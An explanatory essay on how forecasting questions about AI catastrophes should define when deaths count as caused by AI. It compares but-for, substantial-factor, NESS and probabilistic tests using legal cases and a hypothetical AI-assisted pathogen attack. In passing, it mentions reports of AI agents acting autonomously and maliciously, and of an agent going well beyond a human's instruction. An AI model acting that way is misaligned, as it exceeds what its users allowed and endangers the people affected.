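# Causal standards for counting deaths as AI-caused in forecasting questions

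## What a question must settle before a death counts as caused by AI

In forecasting questions about AI disasters, people estimate the probability that AI will kill some number of humans by some date. The number and the date are easy to specify, but "cause" (or "kill", or "due to") is harder to define because a large disaster has many causes and AI may be only one of them. The question therefore needs a causal clause, which defines the link required between AI and the deaths.

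Suppose a group uses an AI model to help design a pathogen, releases it, and two million people die. Did AI cause those deaths? Such scenarios are already a public concern. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed readers to a RAND report with nine strategies for stopping bad actors from making deadly bioweapons with AI.

People can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether AI caused the deaths, because they apply different causal tests. Suppose a group designs a pathogen with a model's help and releases it, and people die. One reader says AI didn't cause the deaths if the group would have built the same pathogen from textbooks and old papers. Another says it did, because the model did a large share of the design work, regardless of what the group could have managed without it. A third says it didn't, because people chose to release the pathogen, and that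 choice came between the model's help and the deaths.

- **But-for test:** AI caused the event if the event would not have happened without AI.
- **Substantial contribution:** AI caused the event if its part in producing it was large enough, whether or not the event needed it.
- **Proximate cause:** in law, a factual cause that is close enough to the harm, or whose risks include the harm, for us to attribute the harm to it.

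(The lawyer's answer isn't the only one that proximate cause allows. Someone who thinks that help with bioweapons is exactly the risk that makes such a model dangerous could apply the same test and say yes.)

### Questions, criteria and resolvers

Somebody will eventually have to declare the answer to a forecasting question. The resolution criteria state which events make the answer yes or no, and the resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies them. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* illustrates the difference that criteria make. It gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as an example of a poor question, and whether a named NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record as an example of a good one.

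Many public questions about AI catastrophe are on Metaculus, a forecasting platform (Metaculus, 2026). Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators edit and approve the better ones. Users then enter probabilities, which they can revise until the question closes. People usually quote the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Only administrators can resolve a question, but the criteria for a few questions that staff consider especially important name a "Resolution Council", an individual or group with the authority to decide how the question resolves.

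Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, which suits causal clauses well. If two careful forecasters interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. To avoid this, administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question isn't. The pathogen case could go either way. If the text sets a but-for test and investigators can't find out what the group would have managed alone, Ambiguous seems right. If the facts are clear and the text just says "cause", annulment fits better. Nobody gets a score in either case, so the forecasts are of little use.

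The other main source of forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June through October 2022. Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting existential risks* (2023) reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) and 89 were experts. They estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons or disease would cause a catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dead within five years) or extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), and also answered dozens of shorter-range questions. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI. Four months of argument barely changed either group's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

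The XPT had a written definition of "due to AI", but not every question does. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) went up for review on a RAND platform in June 2025, with a ten-year horizon. Its description was only a link to a news story. The three readers of the pathogen case could all forecast on that question in good faith while each interpreting it differently.

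The writer of a causal clause makes three choices, and a writer who says nothing about them leaves them to the resolver.

### The event or each death

AI can be a cause of the event that kills people or a cause of each person's death, and two questions from FRI show how easily a writer moves between the two. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which future events would change their minds on extinction from AI, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One of these, "Warning shots", requires that AI systems cause an event that kills at least 200 people or does at least $2 billion in damage, and gives the release of an infectious agent as an example. Another, "AI-related deaths", requires that AI systems cause the deaths of more than a million people.

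Under an event-level clause, the resolver has to link AI to the outbreak and then link the outbreak to the deaths. The second link is ordinary epidemiology, so a patient who died because hospitals were full or because a government mishandled the quarantine plausibly counts. Under a death-level clause, the resolver has to link AI to each death, and every bad decision between the two weakens that link.

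The number of deaths that pass the but-for test also depends on whether the resolver applies it to each death or to the event as a whole, and on how specifically they define the event. Suppose that without the model the group would have released a cruder strain, which would have killed 1.2 million of the same two million people. If the resolver applies the test to each death, only the 800,000 victims who would have survived without AI count, so a question with a threshold of one million resolves no. If they apply it to the event and define that as this outbreak, with this pathogen, all two million deaths count, because the outbreak would not have happened without AI. If they define the event as an attack by this group with a pathogen, no deaths count, because such an attack would have happened anyway.

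Event-level wording can also miss deaths. A faulty AI tool that slightly worsens triage in thousands of hospitals might kill a great many people without causing any identifiable event. Question writers often address this by allowing a "series" of related events, but then people disagree about what "related" means.

As McCaslin and colleagues summarise it, the first half of the XPT definition concerns the cause of the deaths, and the second half concerns events that would not have occurred but for AI.

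### Fact or attribution

Whether the deaths would have happened without AI is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether it is fair to blame the deaths on AI, because that is a question of attribution.

The but-for test belongs on the factual side and resembles how people ordinarily judge causes, by imagining the world with one thing removed. Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* quotes a researcher who says that how we imagine this depends on the subject. We use a mental model of physical forces to judge collisions between billiard balls, but our sense of how people behave to judge whether one person helped another. The pathogen case mostly requires the second kind of judgment, because a resolver has to assess the group members' skill, patience and other options to decide whether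 they would have succeeded without the model.

Factual causes are also far too numerous. The pathogen would not have existed without electricity, the company that sold the lab equipment, or the teacher who got the group's leader interested in biology. A question about deaths caused by electricity should not resolve yes on these grounds. Lawyers use proximate cause to narrow the list, which relies on judgements about closeness and risk. Substantial contribution falls between the two because it combines a fact with a judgement. Investigators could at least estimate how much of the design work the model did, but someone has to decide how much is "large enough".

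Forecasting platforms want questions that leave little room for discretion, and limiting a question to factual causation does not fully achieve this. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check that they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant look into the future and tell you definitively whether the criteria had come true? An attribution test does badly on this check because the clairvoyant would see everything that happened and still have to decide what is fair. The but-for test also has trouble, because she would need to know what would have happened without the AI, and she can see only the actual future.

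One common approach is to let experts decide. In "Repeated AI harms", another question from *Conditional Trees*, a panel has to conclude that the damage "would not have occurred in the absence of AI systems used by the company". The resolver can then look up the panel's conclusion instead of judging what would have happened without AI, but forecasters have to predict what the panel will conclude.

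### What counts as AI acting

So far "AI" has meant a model that people used as a tool. A question writer could instead mean a system that malfunctions or pursues its own ends without any human wanting the result, or a technology so widespread that it is part of the background to every event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts six commonly discussed risks along seven dimensions, including intent and entity. Most causal clauses have to specify at least these two.

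The questions in *Conditional Trees* differ on whether harm that people intended counts. "AI-related deaths" requires a panel to find that the humans nominally in control of the AI's decisions did not intend the deaths. The pathogen case presumably fails that condition, however much of the work the model did, because the group wanted people to die. The question was probably meant to exclude such cases, since the expert's original prompt described powerful AI systems that control things in the physical world, with loss of human control over the military as an example. Another question in the set focuses on people using AI as a tool, and counts a credible report that "an AI was used to create a weapon" able to kill 100,000 people.

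A third question may not exclude misuse, though it appears to. It counts "accidental" deaths from privately developed AI systems, and defines accidental as unintended by the groups that designed or deployed those systems. If our group used a company's chatbot, the company designed and deployed the model and did not intend the deaths, so on a literal reading two million deliberate killings would count as accidental. If the group downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, the group arguably deployed it, and the deaths would not count.

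Requiring a malfunction or an independent goal makes a question harder to resolve. Metaculus' guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that even a clairvoyant would struggle to answer, since it is unclear how anyone would tell one sort of AI goal from another. Axios reported recent cases of AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously, so a resolver may one day have to classify a disaster in which a human gave an instruction and an agent went well beyond it.

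The background-technology problem grows with time. If every laboratory in 2050 runs on AI, every engineered pathogen will have AI somewhere in its history, and perhaps no laboratory could work without it. A bare but-for test would then count nearly all deaths caused by laboratories as caused by AI. The XPT definition partly guards against this because it requires AI's involvement to be substantial and to fall within a year before the event.

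### Why a forecaster cares

Forecasters on these platforms earn scores that depend on how each question resolves. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* begins with a naive rule under which your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome. That rule rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes 80% would expect a score of 0.68 by saying 80% and 0.80 by saying 100%. Under a proper scoring rule, your expected score is highest when you report the probability you believe. But this is the probability that the question resolves yes, which may differ from the probability of the event that worried you.

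In symbols, with the sum running over the different ways the future could go:

P(yes) = Σ P(scenario) × P(resolver answers yes, given the scenario and the wording)

The first factor is a view about the world, and the second depends on the question's text. The text alone can change a forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two forecasters agree completely about the period up to 2050. They think there is a 3% chance that people kill a million others with a weapon they could not have made without AI, a 2% chance that people do so with a weapon that AI did much to design but that they would have made anyway, and a 1% chance that an AI system kills a million people without anyone intending it. For simplicity, at most one of these happens. Both forecasters should say 4% on a question with a but-for clause, 6% with a substantial-contribution clause, and 1% with a proximate-cause clause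 under which a deliberate human attack breaks the causal chain. So if one answers 6% on one site and the other answers 1% on another, they haven't disagreed. Two people can also both say 4% while expecting quite different disasters, which I suspect is harder to spot.

A forecasting question must settle how much AI has to contribute before an outcome counts as AI's, because the answer can change the forecast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, faced with a contest question about whether an AI song would chart, asked whether a human composition with an AI singer would qualify, or an AI draft that people had rewritten. The commenter's estimates ranged from about 80% to 5% "depending on the judging criteria". This is one person's forecast about pop music, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for mass deaths, but questions about those deaths have the same ambiguity.

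The wording also mattered for the bonuses in the XPT. FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay participants, so it offered bonuses partly for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. A participant who wanted the bonus had to guess how others would read "due to AI" as well as how likely they thought the outcome was.

People who only see the result are worse placed than any of these forecasters, because they usually see just a headline and a percentage. Metaculus' *question checklist* has moderators check that the headline neither overstates nor understates the resolution criteria. This is difficult with "Will AI cause...?" because the headline only has room for the word "cause", which takes a paragraph to define in the criteria.

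## The but-for test

To apply the but-for test, a resolver compares the actual world, in which AI played some part and people died, with the most similar world in which AI didn't play that part. AI caused the deaths if they don't happen in the second world.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of this comparison in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, accounts like his evaluate claims about what would have happened by how similar other possible worlds are to ours. Andreas and Guenther (2022) say that an event e depends on an event c if and only if, were c not to occur, e would not occur. For a forecasting question, c is AI's part and e is the disaster. The comparison has to be with the most similar world without AI's part, because otherwise people could get any answer they wanted by changing other facts too.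 A resolver who removes AI from the pathogen case can't also remove the group's money or give the police better luck.

Lawyers call the same relation factual cause, and § 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, defines it by the same test. A person's conduct need only be one of many necessary conditions, and the others can be innocent or wrongful. So if an AI model and a health ministry's negligence were both necessary for an outbreak, both caused it. The Institute's earlier Restatements also let courts ask whether conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts accepted the Institute's reasons for dropping this alternative and adopted the but-for standard for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

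### How a court read "results from"

Question writers often leave "caused by" or "results from" undefined. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what "results from" means in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in 2010 after a binge that included marijuana, oxycodone and heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a 20-year minimum sentence for a dealer when death "results from" use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

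The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count because "results from" in ordinary English means but-for causation. Justice Scalia gave the example of a baseball game in which the leadoff batter hits a home run. If the team wins 1–0, the win resulted from the home run, even though it also required good pitching. If the team wins 5–2, nobody would say the win resulted from the home run, because the team would have won without it. A factor can also be a but-for cause when it is fatal only in combination with others. Poison is a cause of a sick man's death if he would have lived without it, however much his diseases contributed.

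The government had wanted a looser test, under which the heroin only had to contribute to the fatal mixture. The Court objected that nobody could say how much contribution was enough, such as whether the drug had to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or 5 percent.

The Court also noted that it had read "because of", "based on" and "by reason of" as but-for language, and that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had meant that. A resolver who followed this reasoning would treat "deaths resulting from AI" as a but-for clause. Forecasting platforms don't have to follow it, though. Part of the argument applies only to criminal law, where courts read ambiguous statutes in the defendant's favour.

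The stricter reading may not have changed much in practice. Weinstein (2019) argues that it changed the scope of the penalty little, if at all, and reports that the number of people sentenced under the provision had risen by nearly 200 percent since 2013. More overdoses or more prosecutions could explain the rise, so the rise is weak evidence about how courts applied the test. But it's a reason not to assume that a stricter clause will produce fewer yes answers.

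### What to remove

The instruction to remove AI's part is incomplete because the resolver must also decide what replaces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates the difficulty with a defendant who negligently destroys a life preserver, after which a sailor drowns. The imagined world without that act could have a working life preserver on board, or one that heavy seas destroyed anyway.

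With AI there is a further choice, because a resolver could remove one model, one use of AI, or the whole technology. Suppose the group in the pathogen case had a fallback in case the model was unavailable. Whether AI caused the outbreak then depends on both the fallback and the thing removed:

| The group's fallback | Remove this model | Remove AI help with the design | Remove all AI |
|---|---|---|---|
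| A rival company's model, equally good | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| A virologist who needs a laboratory run by AI | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| A virologist who can work in any laboratory | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| None | Cause | Cause | Cause |

The outbreak itself is the same in every cell.

Human fallbacks may also be able to replace any one AI system but not all of them at once. An army might have enough pilots to take over from the software on any one of its AI-guided drones, but not on ten thousand at the same time. If those drones destroyed a city, AI as a whole would be a but-for cause of the destruction even though no single drone's software would be.

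A court usually has a particular defendant, so it imagines what would have happened without that defendant's conduct. A forecasting question about AI in general has no defendant. Removing all AI is probably the natural reading, but it's also the hardest to imagine. If every AI system stopped working on the morning of the attack, hospitals and power grids might fail, causing a separate disaster. If nobody had ever invented AI, people would be doing the work AI does there, but history would have diverged decades earlier and the group might never have met. A question writer can avoid most of these problems by describing the comparison world, for example as one where the group had every tool it actually had except AI models.

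### Two fires and twenty-six mills

Even with the comparison fixed, the but-for test gives odd results when something else would have done the same damage. The classic case is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920). Sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which merged with a fire of unknown origin and burned Jacob Anderson's property. A jury awarded him damages. On the usual reading, given in Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, the railway's fire wasn't a but-for cause because the other fire would have done all the damage alone, but the railway was still liable.

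The but-for test has trouble with overdetermination, where two or more causes were each enough to produce the same result. Suppose a railway's fire and another fire reach a property together, and either alone would have burned it. If the railway's fire wasn't a cause because the other fire was enough, then the other fire wasn't a cause either, and the test implies that nothing caused the property to burn. Similarly, an AI system and a human commander might independently fire missiles that hit a city at the same time, when either strike alone would have destroyed it. The city would still have been destroyed without AI, so a question with a plain but-for clause resolves no.

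American tort law adds a rule for these cases. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* explains that under § 27 of the third Restatement, each of several acts counts as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Sebok (2024) reads this as firmly adopting the *Anderson* position, even when the other cause was innocent. A question writer who copies only the but-for sentence leaves out this exception. In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether to accept the rule, because nobody had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

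Kohn notes that few modern cases apply *Anderson*, perhaps because investigators seldom find two truly simultaneous causes, but expects infectious disease to bring it back into use. In one of Kohn's examples, a woman catches COVID-19 at a lunch with two infected colleagues, either of whom would probably have infected her alone. Two pathogens circulating at once could raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

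Pre-emption is probably more common. Suppose the railway's fire had reached the property an hour before the other one. Nearly everyone would say that the railway's fire destroyed it, since nothing was left for the other fire to burn. But the property would have burned either way, so neither fire passes the but-for test. Lewis eventually proposed a fairly radical revision of his theory because of doubts about how it handled pre-emption. Every fallback in the table, such as a virologist who was ready to do the design work but never had to, is a pre-empted cause.

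Courts sometimes repair the but-for test by requiring that a cause make the harm happen sooner. Forecasting questions have deadlines, so whether AI counts as a cause can depend on when the question closes. Suppose the group releases its pathogen in 2045 with AI's help and would have managed it in 2047 without. If the question closes at the end of 2046, AI caused the deaths, because they would not have happened by then without it. But a resolver could say that the deaths would have happened anyway if the question closes in 2050. To prevent this, the question writer has to specify whether a similar disaster two years later counts as the same event.

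The but-for test also has trouble when many small contributions combine to cause harm. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case discussed in Wright's *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. Each discharge was too small to do any harm alone, and removing any one of them would apparently have left the stench just as ruinous. The court still held that all the defendants had caused the injury.

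This problem is less serious for a question about AI as a whole, because the resolver can remove all the AI systems together. If AI ran all 26 mills, it would pass the but-for test. The problem returns when AI and people both contribute to the harm. Suppose that 15 mills are enough to ruin the land, and that AI runs six of the 26 and people run the other 20. Without AI, the remaining 20 mills would still ruin the land, so AI would fail the test.

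### Wright's NESS test

Wright answers all three problems with the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which he developed from work by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it.

To apply this test to AI, you list a set of conditions that were actually present and together were enough to cause the deaths, then remove AI's part. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, AI contributed. Unlike the but-for test, this test lets you leave a duplicate cause off the list.

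In *Anderson*, the list might contain the railway's fire, dry fuel, oxygen and a building that was still standing. These are enough to burn the building down without the other fire, so the railway's fire contributed. A similar list works for the other fire. If the other fire arrives an hour late, its list is incomplete because no building is left, so only the railway's fire contributed. For the mills, the list contains AI's six mills and nine of the human ones. Those 15 are enough, but the nine human mills alone are not, so AI's mills contributed.

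According to Wright, the plaintiff in *Anderson* had to prove only that the railway's fire was a material or substantial factor, not that it was enough on its own. The jury instructions that the Minnesota Supreme Court quoted support this, since they made the railway liable if its fire was "a material or substantial element" in the damage. So the Restatement's rule for two sufficient causes may be narrower than the case it comes from, and NESS would cover both.

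In a forecasting question, a NESS clause would count deaths from the pathogen that the group designed with a model but could have built from textbooks. The model's work helped produce the pathogen, and the group did not use the textbook route. In the previous section's invented example, both forecasters would move from 4% to 6%, because they would now include the 2% chance of such an attack.

It would also have the resolver investigate what the model did instead of how the group would have managed without it. Tetlock's clairvoyant could do most of this investigation by looking at the actual future, though she would still need to know what is generally enough to make a pathogen.

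However, NESS counts very small causes. Wright's proposed rule covers any causally relevant part of the completed story, "no matter how minimal", so a model that fixed one bug in the group's software could count. He also concedes that nobody can expect jurors to apply the test in full, and volunteer forecasters are unlikely to do much better. A NESS clause would need plainer wording and a minimum size for the causal contribution.

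Philosophers haven't settled on NESS either. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) combines a formal version of NESS with a condition that the cause make a difference. Andreas and Guenther argue that the strategy that counterfactual accounts use to solve overdetermination and pre-emption gives wrong results for "switches", which change the route to a result without changing the result. The standard example is a railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks to the same station. Someone who thinks the group would have obtained its pathogen without the model may see the model as a switch, and would not want the deaths to count.

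### Working with probabilities

A resolver will rarely know for certain what would have happened without AI. Let p1 be the chance of the event with AI and p0 the chance in the same circumstances without it. The share of the risk attributable to AI is:

(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose the probability of a disaster is 10% with AI (p1) and 2% without it (p0). In 1,000 runs of the same decades, there would be about 100 disasters with AI and 20 without, so AI multiplies the risk by five. The attributable share is (10 − 2)/10, or 80%. We need two assumptions to conclude from this that, if a disaster happens, there is an 80% chance that AI was necessary for it.

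One assumption is that p0 describes the same world with only AI removed. Estimates from places where people didn't use AI may not satisfy this assumption. If armies buy AI when they expect a war, countries with AI will have more wars even if the AI has no effect.

The other assumption is that AI never prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Then the 20 disasters that happen without AI are all among the 100 that happen with it, and the remaining 80 needed AI. But if AI prevents ten of the 20, perhaps by speeding up vaccine design, only ten of the 100 disasters would have happened anyway, so 90 needed AI. If only the first assumption holds, then, the true share is at least 80% and could be as high as 100%. If AI prevents more disasters than it causes, the formula gives a negative share, even though AI was necessary for some of the disasters that happened.

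A forecaster who accepts both assumptions should answer 8% to a but-for question about this event, because two of the ten percentage points would have been there anyway.

The shares attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In an example from the American Law Institute, asbestos multiplies a worker's risk of lung cancer by five, smoking multiplies it by 12, and both together multiply it by 60. By the formula, the share attributable to asbestos is (60 − 12)/60, or 80%, and the share attributable to smoking is (60 − 5)/60, or about 92%. These shares overlap because most of the cancers would not have occurred without both exposures. Similarly, if AI's share of a set of deaths is 80%, the share attributable to other causes can still be more than 20%.

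The formula gives a probability above one half whenever AI more than doubles the risk. Courts have used the same reasoning in cases about toxic substances. If a sound study finds that exposure more than doubles the incidence of a disease, a jury may conclude that the exposure more likely than not caused the plaintiff's case. The Institute warns against treating doubled risk as a strict threshold, because facts about the individual can move the probability either way. For example, ruling out other known causes raises it. Similarly, a resolver who learned that the group had no trained biologist should go above 80%.

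An 80% probability would be enough for a resolver who decides on the balance of probabilities, but not for one who requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in Burrage's case.

Some causal clauses use probability without accounting for how much AI raised the risk. For example, a clause might require that the event was "extremely unlikely without AI", which a resolver might read as a chance below 1%. The example above would fail because p0 is 2%, even though AI raised the risk fivefold and was probably necessary. An event whose risk AI raised from 0.9% to 1% would pass, even though the attributable share is only 10%.

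The clause depends on p0 alone, so it's especially likely to exclude disasters that were fairly likely anyway. If AI raised the chance of a war from 30% to 90%, the war would fail the clause by a wide margin, although the attributable share is two thirds. Another resolver might ask how likely this particular group was to succeed, given everything investigators had learned, and could reach the opposite answer from the same text. A question writer who wants to measure AI's effect on the risk would do better to require that AI multiplied the event's probability by some minimum factor, for example two. Any such threshold is arbitrary, which was also the Supreme Court's complaint about the looser test in *Burrage*, but forecasters would at least know what it was.

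### When AI is part of everything

The but-for test also counts too many causes, since every disaster has necessary conditions as remote as the electricity in the pathogen case. This is tolerable in tort law because courts only consider causes that involve someone's wrongful conduct. A question about deaths caused by AI usually has no such restriction.

Once AI is in hospitals, armies and power grids, many deaths will pass the but-for test. Suppose an AI scheduler delays a train by ten minutes and the train is then hit by a flood. The passengers would have lived without the delay, so under the test AI caused their deaths. Deaths in a large war in 2045 would probably pass too, because without AI the generals would have had different weapons and intelligence, and that war would not have happened. Even deaths from an AI system that saves lives overall could pass. If hospitals use a system that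 saves three million patients but kills a million others whom human doctors would have saved, AI caused a million deaths under a test applied to each death, although an estimate of excess deaths would show none.

A time limit, like the one-year limit in the XPT, excludes older influences, such as the AI tutor that taught one of the generals in 2030. It doesn't exclude the train scheduler, which was running that morning. It could also exclude deaths that most people would want to count, such as those from a pathogen that a group designed with AI and stored for three years before releasing it.

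Requiring AI's part to be "substantial" is a more direct way to try to exclude the scheduler, but it helps only if "substantial" refers to the size of AI's contribution and the question writer says how to judge that size. In the first two Restatements, any necessary condition of a harm was automatically substantial, so a resolver who used the word in that sense would exclude nothing that had already passed the but-for test.

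Courts have other ways to deal with coincidences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually don't treat an act as a cause if it didn't raise the probability of the harm, even when the harm would not have happened without it. A delay doesn't make floods more likely, so the scheduler would no longer count as a cause.

The but-for test can also remove only the faulty part of an action rather than the whole action. When a tree fell on a speeding train, the train would have missed it at almost any other speed, faster or slower. The court had to decide whether the speeding, rather than the driving itself, was necessary for the accident, and arguably it wasn't. The equivalent question for AI is whether the deaths would have happened if the system had worked as its designers intended. This test would exclude most cases where AI is merely in the background. It would also exclude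 many cases of misuse, since a model can work as intended and still help someone design a pathogen.

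## Substantial contribution and principal cause

The but-for test excludes a cause if another cause would have produced the same outcome without it, and it includes causes that contributed very little. American courts have tried to correct both faults with the word "substantial", which also appears in the XPT's definition of "due to AI". Lawyers have argued for decades about what the word means, and the American Law Institute has now abandoned it.

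### The substantial-factor test

Under § 431 of the Institute's second Restatement of tort law (1965), a person's negligent conduct is a legal cause of harm if it is "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm" and no other rule of law relieves the person of liability. Justia's *CACI No. 430. Causation*, which reproduces a California jury instruction and its legal sources, quotes this section and a court's statement that California has definitively adopted this test.

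Section 433 lists three considerations for deciding whether a factor was substantial. The first is how many other factors contributed and how much effect they had. The second is whether the conduct set off forces that kept operating until the harm occurred, or only created a situation that was harmless until something else acted on it. The third is how much time passed between the conduct and the harm.

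In the pathogen case, this list gives mixed results. The model did much of the design work, which favours calling its contribution substantial. But a design is harmless until somebody builds the pathogen, which counts against it. The lapse of time is no obstacle if the group released the pathogen within weeks, but it might be if the pathogen sat in a freezer for three years. Section 433 has no rule for weighing these considerations against each other.

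According to the majority in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another* (2021), the test began as a narrow exception for cases like the two fires, where no cause passes the but-for test. Courts then extended it to asbestos and other toxic substances. In an asbestos case, it may be clear that asbestos made a worker ill and that several companies exposed him to it, but nobody can work out which exposures were necessary.

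In all other cases the first two Restatements still required but-for causation. But they used "substantial factor" for those cases too, so the phrase covered both the usual test and its exception. Many readers also took the phrase to be about proximate cause, which the Institute had not intended. H2O's *Restatement Second, Section 433, On Substantial Factor*, an online casebook page, summarises the section as being about proximate cause.

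Lawyers also disagree about whether a but-for cause can fail to be substantial. A federal appeals court has called the standards in the second and third Restatements "essentially identical", which suggests that every but-for cause is substantial. However, that reading would make the list in § 433 pointless.

A resolver who borrows the legal meaning could therefore surprise forecasters. Suppose again that the group designed its pathogen with a model but could have built it from textbooks. In the everyday sense, the model contributed substantially because it did much of the design. Under the second Restatement it probably didn't, because the group didn't need it. The exception for duplicate causes wouldn't apply, since it covers only causes that were both operating, and nobody was working from the textbooks. So a forecaster who reads "substantial" in the legal sense may make the same forecast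 as under a but-for clause.

### Why the Institute dropped it

*Doull* concerned Laura Doull, who went to a medical practice three times in the spring of 2011 because she was short of breath. A nurse practitioner attributed this to asthma and allergies, but Doull had blood clots in her lungs. They led to a rare heart and lung disease, and she died in 2015. The jury decided that the nurse had been negligent but that the negligence had not caused the death. An expert for the defence had testified that the disease was already so established that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. Doull's family argued that the judge should have used the substantial-factor test because there were several possible causes.

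The majority rejected the argument, though they left the older test in place for asbestos and toxic substances. They objected to that test partly because it was vague, and quoted the complaint in *The insubstantiality of the "substantial factor" test for causation*, by Sanders and two co-authors, that it "gives no clear guidance to the factfinder".

They also thought the test could be too strict. Under the state's model instruction, a substantial factor had to be "a material and important ingredient", so a jury could excuse someone whose contribution was small but necessary. A resolver could make the same mistake with an AI model that supplied one missing step the group could never have found on its own.

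The test could also be too lenient. Jurors might see that the *negligence* was substantial and forget to check whether it made any difference. Missing a lung clot three times sounds substantial, even if the patient would have died anyway. Similarly, if investigators published a long, alarming transcript of a model explaining how to grow a pathogen, a resolver might call that a substantial contribution without checking whether the group used any of it.

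The remaining objection was that deciding what is "substantial" is partly a policy judgement about who should pay, and courts already use proximate cause to make that judgement.

Justice Lowy, joined by one colleague, agreed with the result but wanted to keep the test for cases with several causes. He argued that it focuses jurors on what happened and whether the defendant played a part in it, while a but-for instruction leads them to speculate about "what if" and "if only". That speculation, he said, helps defendants, who can blame somebody who isn't in the courtroom. He also saw little sign that the test had confused anyone in Massachusetts, and pointed out that the majority's replacement needed several instructions. The majority replied that nobody had shown the old practice was working well either.

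Some other authorities support Lowy's view. In a case about a 12-year-old who drowned, the Supreme Court of California chose the substantial-factor instruction over the but-for one. Robertson (2009) argues more generally that a restatement probably should not lightly discard a well-established doctrine. But according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, more than two thirds of American jurisdictions require but-for causation in most cases.

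Lowy's first argument is stronger for forecasting than for courts, because Tetlock's clairvoyant can see only what actually happened. However, Lowy also says that a substantial factor must make a difference to whether the event occurs, except in rare cases like the two fires. If so, the jury still has to imagine the world without that factor, and the advantage mostly disappears. The court itself had earlier indicated that a judge who gives a substantial-factor instruction would be wrong to also require a but-for finding. A question writer who wants the benefit of Lowy's first argument has to state explicitly that AI's contribution counts whether or not the event would have happened without it.

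### From "contributed" to "principal"

"Substantial" is one of several words that a causal clause can use for the size of AI's part. It's easy to treat them as interchangeable, but they set different standards:

| Wording | What the resolver must find | How many causes can pass |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributed to the deaths | AI played some part | Any number |
| AI contributed substantially or materially | AI's part was above some minimum size | Several |
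| AI was the primary cause | AI's part was larger than that of any other cause | One |
| AI was the principal cause | AI was the chief cause and the others were secondary | One |

"Primary cause" and "principal cause" are close to synonyms, with no fixed difference in English. But "primary" can also mean first in time. If a false alarm from an AI system starts a war and generals then escalate it for a month, AI is the primary cause in that sense, but probably not the principal one. The terms may also differ in how much larger AI's contribution must be than that of any other cause. If AI accounts for 40% of a disaster and two other causes account for 30% each, AI's contribution is the largest, but many people would hesitate to say that the disaster was "principally" due to AI. Metaculus's Ragnarök questions on global catastrophes use that word. The choice of article also matters, since "*a*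 primary cause" allows several.

I doubt that "materially" and "substantially" differ much. The Massachusetts instruction used "material" to explain what "substantial" meant.

The distinction between the second row and the bottom two matters most for catastrophes that people and AI cause together. Suppose an AI early-warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles. A general has time to check the report against satellite images but doesn't, and orders a counterattack that kills a million people. The false report and the general's decision both contributed substantially, so a question that asks for a "substantial contribution" resolves yes. If the clause says "principal cause", the resolver has to weigh one against the other, and the question resolves yes only if the report outweighs the decision. If neither outweighs the other, there is no principal cause and the question resolves no, even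 if everyone agrees that AI did a great deal to bring about the deaths.

Choosing the principal cause is difficult because there is often no common scale for comparing causes. When two causes were both necessary, asking which contributed more is like asking whether length or width contributes more to a rectangle's area.

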